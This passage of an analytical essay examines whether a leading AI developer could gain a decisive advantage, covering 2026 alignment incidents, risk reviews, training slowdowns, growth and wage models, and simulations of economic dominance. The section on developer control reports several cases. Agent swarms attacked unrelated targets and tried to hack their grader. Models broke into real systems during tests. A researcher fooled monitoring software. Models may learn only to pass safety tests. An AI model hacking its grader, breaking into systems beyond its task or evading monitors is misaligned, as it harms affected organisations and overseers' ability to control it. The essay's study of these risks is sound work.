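AI systems misbehaved sooner and more crudely than in the scenario, where Agent-4 hides its disloyalty until late 2027. AI agents were breaking loose inside OpenAI by May 2026, and in July they attacked other companies, as Yudkowsky and colleagues describe. A call to slow down also came earlier than in the scenario, and from a company's chief executive instead of a leaker. The most dramatic predictions, such as the theft of a leading model and the arrival of superhuman AI researchers, are for 2027 and can't be judged yet. Axios reported in *First look* (2026) that Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, has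 proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040.

Aschenbrenner's record is also mixed. He predicted that models would outpace many university graduates by 2025 or 2026, which has held up for written tasks such as programming and contest mathematics. He also thought open models would struggle to keep up once companies stopped publishing their methods, but their lag shrank in the first half of 2026. The government project he predicted is not due until 2027 or 2028.

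### Whether the developer controls its system

All six courses assume that the system does what its developer wants. If it doesn't, a developer that keeps it in-house gives it access to the next model's training, and one that hands it to an army gives it weapons. The best public evidence on this assumption concerns Anthropic, which publishes long assessments of its models and lets outsiders review them.

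In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as a security blogger explains in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They thought the company's evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

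The main reason for calling a model safe is that it is too weak to do serious harm, but a developer approaching superintelligence uses its lead to make the model stronger. By the time a system could give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, that reason would no longer hold.

Several incidents in 2026 show what can happen when people have imperfect control over AI models with present abilities. Britain's AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and the institute left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model acted outside the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

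Anthropic also found four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during other tests, described in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had left them connected. The mistake makes the break-ins less alarming, because a model that believes its target is simulated has less reason to hold back. But Anthropic went too far when it told Congress that the misconfiguration explained such incidents better than misaligned goals did, and it later retreated from that claim.

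The OpenAI case is harder to excuse. Amodei describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that graded them. He fears that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

There is some evidence on the other side. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic posing as a misbehaving AI and disabled or fooled its monitoring software with modest effort. But if the monitors had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, they would have caught the plan almost immediately, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026). METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same. This protection depends on AI systems continuing to plan in writing that people can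 read.

The reviews also have limits. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR's staff are socially too close to the AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any power METR has. That is a fair criticism of METR as a regulator, but it doesn't undermine the October review much, because a reviewer too friendly to Anthropic would be unlikely to call the company's evidence so inadequate.

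Even a better reviewer would struggle to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that nobody has a settled method for doing so. A model that scores well on a safety test may only have learned to pass the test. The warning could also come late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

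### Spending the lead on safety

A developer worried about losing control of its models can use its lead to slow down. This gives its researchers time to study the models they have, but the developer gives up some income and some of its head start. To do this, it needs a long enough lead and managers who can recognise when to stop. Rivals can respond by slowing down too, or by catching up.

Amodei argued for this in a September 2026 essay. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of powerful ones, but that researchers can learn far more from today's models, and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Goertzel (2026) recounts in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly backed the essay, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis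 backed it more cautiously, and the White House pushed back. Cotra notes that by late September both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing some of their training to improve safety.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that no incident had prompted the decision. He called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

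Anthropic also began an experimental waiting period. For 14 days after it develops a new frontier model, it will not use the model for research that makes later models more capable. This directly limits the first of the six courses. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of what these measures would achieve:

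| Measure | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the take-off | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, and about 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months to the same two milestones |

The first figure is surprisingly small, probably because Anthropic's other research continues, so the run that starts in January can use whatever the researchers discover in the meantime. A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies again to every new model. All the estimates are very uncertain, and Lifland thinks the first is slightly too low.

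If the estimate is roughly right, the training delay postponed dangerous capabilities only slightly. It may still have been worthwhile if Anthropic used the six weeks to make its weights harder to steal. The delay probably didn't reduce the company's lead much, either. Investors did not seem worried. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading after the announcement, though one morning's trading is weak evidence of the delay's long-term effect on the company.

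Amodei wants to stay near the front to encourage what he calls a "race to the top", in which competitors copy a safety practice after it helps Anthropic recruit people. He admits that the leader has the most influence of this kind but also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic's progress pushes its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He adds that a company could set an example from second place, and Amodei accepts that this works to some extent. The case for leading is therefore weaker than the case for being close to the front.

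The larger disagreement is about how much time safety requires. Lifland believes making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. The AI Futures Project would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But even the extra year or two he hopes for is longer than the American lead. Anthropic can't gain that time by itself, so Amodei's plan calls for coordination among American companies and, eventually, with China.

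## Growth, wages and who receives the income

A developer that slows down loses income, and how much it loses depends on how much AI could add to economic growth. Output per person in developed countries has grown by roughly 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution, and workers have received a fairly constant share of that output. AI that could replace labour might end both patterns.

### How AI could raise growth

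A building firm can buy a second excavator within days, but the machine is useless without a second driver. Because people are scarcer than machines, economies today grow only about as fast as workers become more productive. AI and robots that could do nearly all human work would remove that limit in a few steps:

1. Companies add AI workers as fast as they can buy chips and robots, so the workforce no longer depends on the birth rate.
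2. Some of the AI workers do research, which makes every other worker and machine more productive.
3. Companies spend part of the extra output on more chips and robots, which produce more output in turn.

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, express the simplest case as

Y = AK + BL,

where Y is output, K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers, and A and B are their productivities. Here machines can do everything that workers can. A is also the number of new machines that one machine can build in a year. If A is 0.3 and owners reinvest half of what the machines produce, the stock of machines grows by 15% a year, ignoring wear, even if the population is constant. If research also raises A, the growth rate itself keeps rising. Economists call this explosive growth.

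Faster research alone might not produce explosive growth, because ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates. In Trammell and Korinek's model, automating research alone is enough only if the ratio of the benefit of extra research effort to this growing difficulty is above 1. They cite an estimate of about one third for the whole economy. The estimate is about 5 for computer chips and above 1 for AI software, so explosive growth is more plausible in computing than elsewhere.

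*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models how progress in one field helps others and how higher output pays for more research. In its simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years when AI takes over all software research and just 5% of research in other sectors. Infinite growth is impossible, so the result means that growth would speed up until it met some limit outside the model.

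### The bottleneck reply

Suppose a house takes 20 hours of paperwork and 80 hours of building. If an AI does the paperwork instantly, the same staff can build 25% more houses. A more capable AI would not raise output further until it could also do physical work such as laying bricks.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply this reasoning to the whole economy. If AI became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of GDP, output would be multiplied by

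(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)),

where σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for too little of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. Software is about 2% of American GDP, so with σ at 0.5, infinitely productive software would make the country only 2% richer. Desk work might be a third of GDP. Infinite productivity there would raise output by 50% with σ at 0.5, and by less than 20% with σ at 0.3, the value they prefer. At 0.75, output would more than triple, so the size of the gain depends heavily on a number that is hard to measure.

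Jones and Tonetti also simulate future growth. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and explodes before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

These dates are uncertain. To measure past automation, the two economists asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than workers falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

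The last bottleneck to growth could be the checking of AI systems' work by humans. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), this could still hold back growth after AI had taken over 99% of execution. But people might stop checking if competitors who skipped it grew faster, at least until something went badly wrong.

Bottlenecks last only while machines can't do some essential tasks. Trammell and Korinek point out that people have a finite set of abilities, so machines that matched every human ability could do any new job too. They also doubt that natural resources would stop growth soon, since humanity uses less than one five-thousandth of the solar energy that reaches the Earth. Bottlenecks are therefore a strong objection to forecasts based on today's AI, which mostly does desk work, but a much weaker objection to forecasts that assume a superintelligence with capable robots.

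### RAND's Tool World and Agent World

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a RAND study, compares two extreme futures. In Tool World, AI only helps people, including researchers. In Agent World, AI systems can replace workers and researchers completely and make copies of themselves. Output in Agent World is

Y = K^α [A(H + ωN)]^(1−α),

where K is physical capital, A is technology, H is the number of human workers and N is the number of AI workers. Each AI worker produces as much as ω people, with ω between 1 and 10. The constant α, set at 0.35, is capital's share of income. In Tool World, N is zero and AI can raise output only by helping researchers improve A.

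The number of AI workers depends on how much computing hardware the economy has. Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times for the years 2025 to 2045, varying the uncertain numbers in each run. Growth averaged 5.8% a year in Agent World and 2.0% in Tool World, compared with 1.8% without AI. By 2045, Agent World's economy was on average 3.55 times as large as Tool World's.

A few runs with enormous growth raise that average. The median growth rate in Agent World was 4.6%, which would make its economy only about 65% larger than Tool World's by 2045. Tool World grew faster in 2% of the runs, because AI workers in those runs were few and inefficient. The most important factor was how many AI workers a given amount of computing power could support. Nobody knows this number well, and the highest value in the study is 1,000 times the lowest.

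Partial adoption brought little benefit. Growth accelerated sharply mainly in runs where AI made up more than 90% of the research workforce, because smaller shares did not provide enough researchers to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

The study also estimates that enabling AI workers to start copying themselves one year earlier would be worth about 60% of a year's GDP, which helps explain why companies and governments resist delay. But Tool World would still be the better choice if its greater safety were worth between 1.2 and 2.8 years' GDP, which is small compared with the losses from a catastrophe.

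Agent World is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast. Sytsma assumes that AI workers are safe, at least as productive as the average person, and able to replace people without causing unemployment or unrest. The model also has no rival countries, so it can't show whether one country would outgrow the others.

### Why the forecasts differ

The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his figures and got 0.7 points a year. In forecasts of this kind, AI makes some existing tasks cheaper, output rises to a new level, and growth then returns to its old rate. Larger forecasts assume that AI keeps taking over new tasks or replaces workers altogether.

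| Forecast | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | AI makes some existing tasks cheaper | Less than 0.1 points of extra productivity growth a year |
| Jones and Tonetti, slow case | Automation continues as in the past | 2.5% growth by 2075 |
| Sytsma, Agent World | AI can fully replace workers | 5.8% average growth, 2025–2045 |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast case | All machines improve as they have in the computer industry | Nearly 10% growth by 2040, then an explosion |
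| Davidson and colleagues | AI does all software research and 5% of other research | Explosion within six years |

### Wages

No employer would pay a person $30 an hour for work that an AI system did equally well for $2. If AI could do nearly every job, workers couldn't escape this competition by changing occupations.

Average wages might still rise if output grows faster than labour's share of income falls. In the simple model above, that share is BL / (AK + BL), which falls towards zero as machines multiply. If it fell from 60% to 6% while output grew twentyfold, total wages would double.

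The effect on wages depends on how closely AI can replace people. Trammell and Korinek find that if AI is a perfect substitute, wages stagnate or keep growing at their old slow rate. If people remain even slightly different from machines, abundant machines make human work more valuable and wages rise quickly. Wages can also fall if investors, for example, buy driverless lorries instead of ones for human drivers, leaving the drivers with worse equipment. Competition from machines for scarce land or other resources would also push wages down.

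Wages could rise first and fall later. While a few essential tasks still need people, those who can do them are scarce and can charge a lot, but they lose that advantage once AI can do those tasks too. Some work, such as childcare, sport and religious services, might survive because customers want a human.

### Ownership and taxes

If wages became a small part of the economy, people's incomes would depend mainly on what they owned. The leading developer would not necessarily receive most of the income. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) predicts that physical capital will become the bottleneck once human thinking is no longer essential. In its model, the incomes of both workers and AI providers then shrink relative to the income from physical capital. A developer that rented its chips and owned no factories could lose out to its suppliers. The developer would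 also struggle to charge high prices if a rival had a model almost as good.

People who live mainly on wages tend to save less than people who live on investments, so the gap in wealth could widen by itself. Concentrated wealth would also bring political influence. *Redistributive Policies* also considers a stranger case, in which AI systems keep the proceeds and humans gain nothing from the extra growth.

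Governments that tax wages more heavily than profits would lose part of their tax base. Suppose a country taxes wages at 30% and other income at 15%, and wages fall from 60% to 20% of national income. Its revenue would fall from 24% to 18% of national income. The government would collect as much money as before if the economy grew by a third, but many more people might need support. It could tax profits or computing power more heavily, though companies might then move their profits or data centres abroad.

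### Countries without frontier AI

Most countries have no leading developer to tax. Leicht argues in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that these countries could grow richer in absolute terms while falling far behind in relative terms. American voters can demand a share of AI profits through their own government, but a French or Japanese worker who loses a job to American AI can't.

Other countries could buy access, but the seller or its government can withdraw it. Leicht notes that the first participants in Anthropic's Project Glasswing were all American, and that the US government intervened when the company wanted to widen access. The government later used export controls to temporarily cut off access to Anthropic's Fable 5.

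Building a domestic alternative may make things worse. If a government forces its companies to use a weaker local model, their costs rise and they also need protection from foreign competitors. South Korea and Taiwan protected their industries and later competed successfully abroad, but they were growing faster than the rest of the world at the time. Countries falling behind in AI would be growing more slowly.

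Leicht's argument depends on the best model being worth much more than one a few months older. That is plausible for cyber defence and financial trading, where a model has to compete with an opponent's AI. It is less convincing for a hospital or a furniture factory, which could gain a lot from a Chinese open-weight model. Poorer countries also have a more basic problem because their wages are low. A robot that saves money by replacing a worker on $60,000 a year loses money if it replaces one on $3,000.

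### The evidence from 2026

The leading developers' revenues are large for young companies but small relative to the economy. The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion in late November 2026, less than 0.2% of American GDP and roughly unchanged from two months earlier. OpenAI's losses reportedly exceeded its revenue in the third quarter, so customers and chip suppliers, rather than its owners, are probably getting much of the benefit of its models.

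Many businesses have adopted AI without yet becoming more productive. In a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 French firms, two-thirds of those with 20 or more employees said they used generative AI, but only 31% of the users had already seen productivity gains (Genre and Parpais, 2026). Firms expected larger gains over the next three years, along with moderate job losses.

The best evidence on jobs comes from American payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month and found no widespread job losses. Employment in their sample rose about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and about 4% in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI.

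Young workers did worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in occupations more exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the others, so employment in the more exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace. This was mostly because companies hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more of them. The losses were concentrated in jobs where people use AI to replace tasks, as the substitution argument implies. Base pay, however, had not fallen behind.

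AI may not have caused all of this. The gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for education, some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller difference. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, so high rates are a poor explanation. In October the Banque de France found a similar pattern: permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, with no visible fall in total headcount. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French treasury (DG Trésor), concludes that studies can't yet determine the total effect.

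None of this looks like Agent World so far. That is weak evidence against Agent World arriving later, because today's systems still need people for most jobs, and the models predict dramatic effects only once that changes.

### Upheaval before growth

AI could change the balance of power between states before it visibly raises growth. Companies need time to retrain staff and reorganise around a new technology. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes this as a "productivity J-curve", in which firms first make large investments that the statistics miss, and measured gains appear later. But an intelligence agency could use a superhuman hacking system without waiting for the rest of the economy to adapt.

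The bottlenecks that slow growth may also increase the danger. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that when every link in a chain is essential, an attacker only has to break one. AI that was superhuman only at software might add just 2% to GDP, but someone could still use it to attack the financial system.

Better ships and weapons were enough to shift power between continents before the Industrial Revolution began to raise world growth. By 1700, European states already ruled much of the Americas and dominated the oceans. Those conquests took about two centuries, though, while AI companies can sell a new product within weeks, so growth might appear sooner this time. The argument that power can shift before growth rises is most convincing for cyberattacks, which need little more than a model and computers to run it on. A leader that needed millions of drones or robots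 would have to build factories first, and that investment would show up in GDP.

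## Economic dominance without war

A country that grew rich enough from AI might dominate the others without fighting them. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the leading AI country could produce more than everyone else combined, and eventually over 99% of world output. If so, it could gain a decisive strategic advantage without breaking any international norm. He makes one argument about how economies grow and another about who takes the resources of space. Davidson calls the work speculative, and he sets aside the possibility that rivals would attack before they fell too far behind.

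### Growth that rises with size

Two countries that grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative size. If one produces 2 units and the other 1, the ratio is still 2 after a century. Davidson expects AGI to break this pattern, because a country could spend its output on more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output. Larger economies would then grow faster than smaller ones. A simple equation with this property is

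dY/dt = aY²,

where Y is output and a is a constant. The growth rate is aY, so it doubles whenever output doubles. With a at 0.05 a year, the larger country starts out growing by 10% a year and the smaller one by 5%:

| Year | Larger country | Smaller country | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 9 | 20 | 1.82 | 11 |
| 9.9 | 200 | 1.98 | about 100 |

The equation is only an illustration, and it must fail before year 10, when the larger country's output would become infinite. Shortages of energy, materials or new ideas would slow actual growth, possibly before the ratio had changed much.

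The argument doesn't need infinite growth, however. At 3% growth, a country that produces 50% more than its rival is about 14 years ahead. If both follow the same accelerating path, it stays 14 years ahead. Once output doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, so the leader produces 128 times as much. In Kokotajlo's analogy of two accelerating cars, the distance between them likewise grows while the time between them stays the same.

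### Trade and supply chains

The example treats each country as a closed economy. If countries trade, the larger trading bloc grows faster, whatever the size of its members. The United States produces about 25% of world output, so the countries that produce the other 75% could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest.

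Davidson thinks the AI leader could come to produce more than half of world output. Britain's share rose from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900. A similar eightfold gain relative to everyone else would take the United States from 25% to about 72%, or China from 20% to two thirds. The comparison is weak, because Britain's rise took four centuries and other countries eventually copied its machines. A bloc looks more plausible, since the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia already produce about half of world output, though losing Canada alone would put them below half.

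The leader would also depend on trade, because no country makes everything it needs. For example, only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the most advanced chips. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output by two thirds, which would leave the leader's share unchanged. If output then doubled every year, the leader would recover in less than two years. A gradual withdrawal from trade would reduce output less. But this argument assumes that very fast growth has already begun, and a leader that lost access to ASML's machines before then might never reach it.

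### Copying

One objection Davidson finds fairly convincing is that rivals can copy what the leader has to invent. For example, they can take apart a robot they buy or distil a model they rent.

The leader's own companies would help other countries. Most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are outside the United States, so American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad. A superintelligent system might show workers in a German factory how to build better robots. Those robots would be in Germany and could build the next generation there. If several AI companies were competing for the work, the German firm might also keep most of the profit.

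To prevent this, the American government would have to ban many profitable sales, making the country poorer for a while in order to increase its share of the world economy. Its declared policy is closer to the opposite. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), by the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, describes a plan for "establishing global dominance through technology exports". Davidson sees two likelier ways for a leader to pursue a larger share. The United States and its allies might extend today's limits on chip sales to shut out authoritarian states, or a small group might seize power and run the economy for that purpose.

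Copying would probably stop one country from outgrowing the world, unless a gap of months comes to mean a huge difference in ability, as it could during an intelligence explosion. If the leader were advancing 100 times faster than human engineers work, engineers who took a machine apart to copy it would finish long after the design was obsolete. But followers would have AI systems too, and a Chinese system six months behind might still be good at reverse engineering.

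A bloc might also hold back for fear of setting a precedent that its own members could follow. If 51 of 100 equal partners outgrew the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later outgrow the remaining 25. Davidson doubts this risk would deter a bloc with a shared ideology, or a single country whose government could stop its regions from breaking away.

### Resources in space

Davidson also argues that a leader could take resources nobody yet owns. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever captured most of the rest would have an economy no country on Earth could match.

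It is unclear whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of the resources in space. If it couldn't, space could make existing dominance permanent but would not make a country dominant. On Earth, a leader with 90% of world output would eventually run out of things to invent, and others would catch up. They could not catch up if the leader had taken 90% of the solar system's energy by then.

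*3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for a larger first-mover advantage. In its scenario, solar collectors orbiting the Sun power asteroid mining, which supplies material for more collectors. After four years the first mover would have about 80 times its original collector area, so a rival would need $40 billion to match a project that began with $500 million. One reader replied that any country with the technology would start at once, because none could risk waiting a year. Davidson commented that growth on Earth would probably settle the contest first. Shutting rivals out of space also looks difficult. According to Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?*, rockets could carry shielding against deliberately scattered debris, though it would add a large but manageable amount of weight.

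### One company against the world

Davidson thinks it unlikely but "strikingly plausible" that a single company will outgrow everyone else. It is easier for a company than for a country to refuse trades that help its rivals, but a company starts with very few factories.

He supposes the company has $1 trillion of machines and robots, and nine months before someone else matches its AI. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital. If the company's machines could build copies of themselves every month, nine doublings would give it $512 trillion. Davidson estimates that doubling would take about a year soon after AGI, which would leave the company with only about $1.7 trillion. He later wrote that the nine months should be counted from after an intelligence explosion in software, when better AI could design robots that multiply faster. Even so, the company would have to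 keep its government from intervening and hold its lead for nine months, which is much longer than the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic today.

### RAND's model of decisive economic advantage

Davidson treats copying as an obstacle that the leader must remove. In the RAND study *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) asks how fast copying must be to stop a lead from growing. A decisive economic advantage exists when an early lead produces further gains and the follower's possible policies can't restore the balance soon enough to matter. The term describes how the two economies behave, regardless of how the leader intends to use its wealth.

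The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks three gaps between them: x in technology, z in deployment (how widely the economy uses AI) and h in hardware. Each gap is a logarithm, so 0 means equality and 4.6 means a hundredfold difference. After the leader's head start has ended, the gaps change at the rates

x′ = λx·x + β·min(z, h)

z′ = ρ·x + λz·z − τ·max(z − h, 0)

h′ = μ·y + λh·h,

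where y is the gap in income per person. The last part of the second equation slows deployment when the leader wants to run more AI than its hardware allows. The other letters measure how strongly each gap affects itself or another:

| Symbol | What it measures | Range tested, per year |
|---|---|---|
| λx | Whether a technology gap closes by itself (negative) or widens by itself (positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
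| λz | How fast a deployment gap closes | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How fast a hardware gap closes | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much wider use of AI improves the technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology widens its use | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much higher income adds to hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| τ | How strongly scarce hardware limits deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |

Sytsma distinguishes four cases, according to whether hardware is scarce and how quickly investment follows productivity. A lead fades only if these conditions hold:

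| | Plentiful hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast investment** | λx + λz < 0 and λxλz > βρ | λx + λh + μ < 0 and λx(λh + μ) > βμ |
| **Slow investment** | The same | λx(λh + μ) > βμ, plus further conditions that involve capital |

With scarce hardware, τ must also exceed λz, as it does throughout the ranges tested. With plentiful hardware, slow investment delays the income gap but can't prevent it.

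If λx is positive, better AI speeds up the leader's research more than copying helps the follower. Sytsma calls this an intelligence explosion, and it always makes the lead grow. In the plentiful-hardware case, for example, a positive λx makes λxλz negative, but βρ can't be negative, so the second condition fails.

### Dominance without an intelligence explosion

A lead can also grow when λx is negative. In a "development flywheel", wider use of AI produces data and experience that improve the technology, which in turn leads to wider use.

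In Sytsma's example, λx and λz are both −0.2, and β and ρ are both 0.9. If both gaps are 1 and hardware is plentiful, copying closes each gap at a rate of 0.2 a year, but the other gap widens it at 0.9, so both grow at 0.7. This example meets the condition for a growing lead because βρ (0.81) exceeds λxλz (0.04). In another example, where AI progress has stalled, βρ (0.005) is smaller than λxλz (0.0625), so the lead fades.

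A leader with a flywheel soon needs more computers than it has. It can still extend its lead by spending its higher income on hardware, using the hardware to run more AI, and earning still more. Sytsma calls this a hardware moat. In the flywheel example with fast investment and μ at 0.1, the gap would still grow after hardware became scarce, but at about 0.15 a year instead of 0.7.

### What the simulations found

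Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, drawing each uncertain number at random from its range. The leader got a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, in which outside advantages widened all three gaps. An advantage of 0.5 in technology, for example, would put the leader 65% ahead after a year. The advantages then faded, and the simulation continued to year 20:

| Head start | Investment | Lead fades | Lead grows, but stays below 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
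|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | Fast | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 6 months | Slow | 22.2% | 33.0% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 12 months | Slow | 20.0% | 34.4% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

A longer head start barely changed how often the lead faded, but it made a hundredfold gap more common. The middle group is less alarming than it looks, because the leader's income in those runs was on average only about 30% higher than the follower's after 20 years.

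Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had an intelligence explosion, 80 got there through the hardware moat, and only two through the flywheel alone. The better of Sytsma's explanations for the rarity of pure flywheels is that hardware runs short and the moat takes over. Sytsma also cites their narrow conditions, but the flywheel's own condition is easy to meet, since βρ averages 0.25 across the ranges tested and λxλz never exceeds 0.108 when λx and λz are both negative.

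In a shorter essay with the same title, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma puts the median time to a hundredfold gap at about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one. The fastest runs reached that gap in three years.

The leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower to open a hundredfold gap in 20 years. In Sytsma's earlier study, Agent World's economy was only 3.55 times as large as Tool World's after the same period. The new results therefore depend heavily on the assumption that the technology gap can keep widening.

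### Whether the follower can stop it

Sytsma also tests two responses, which begin when the leader's income reaches five times the follower's. In "full-stack denial", the follower slows the leader's research, restricts its supply of chips and makes it harder to turn income into new hardware. In "ecosystem containment", it keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, for example through technical standards and government purchasing rules. The table gives the share of runs in which each response prevented a hundredfold gap:

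| Response | Strength | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Where strong denial failed, it delayed the hundredfold gap by an average of 1.3 years with an intelligence explosion and 6.9 years without one. The last column is based on only about 82 runs.

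Denial does poorly against an intelligence explosion largely because of how the test is set up. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, but explosive runs have values up to 0.5, so denial can end the explosion only where λx was already close to zero.

Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully, but in the runs without an intelligence explosion, strength seems to matter at least as much as timing. In those runs, moving from weak to strong denial at a fivefold gap raised the success rate from 30% to 93%, while strong denial worked about equally well across the earlier starting points. With an explosion, strong denial prevented a hundredfold gap only about 25% of the time even if it began early, and 11.5% of the time if it began at a fivefold gap.

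A follower with a fifth of the leader's income would also probably be unable to carry out denial. To do so, it would need to control something the leader couldn't replace, such as a chip-making machine or a rare mineral.

### Testing the assumptions

In the model, AI is a perfect substitute for human labour. In an appendix, Sytsma relaxes this assumption and finds that a decisive advantage remains possible, because human work stops limiting output once AI does most of the work. That result holds only if AI and people are fairly good substitutes. Suppose instead that production needs both, and that σ, the measure of substitutability from the last section, is 0.5. If AI already supplied 100 times as much labour as people did, 10% more AI labour would raise total effective labour by only about 0.1%. A leader could then deploy far more AI than its rival and gain little extra income. The bottleneck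 objection to forecasts of explosive growth therefore applies here too.

The model also assumes that AI systems are reliable and do what their owners want. A leader that deployed AI throughout its economy would suffer most if they didn't, so including accidents or loss of control in the model would probably make a lasting lead less common.

The model has no trade in goods between the two blocs, no third country, and no war. In reality, a leader that sold its best AI to the follower would help it catch up, and other countries could sell to both. A follower that expected to fall permanently behind might attack while it still could. Income also isn't the same as power over others. The American economy is roughly 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States can't dictate to Russia because Russia has a large nuclear arsenal.

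The strength of copying stays constant in each run. Sytsma acknowledges that if followers copied harder as they fell further behind, the gap would become large but eventually stop growing.

The country that leads in technology might not be the one that benefits. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) simulates the American and Chinese economies. In the simulation, the United States stays ahead while AI only assists people, but China gains ground once AI agents produce things on their own, because output then depends more on the number of agents and how fast they improve.

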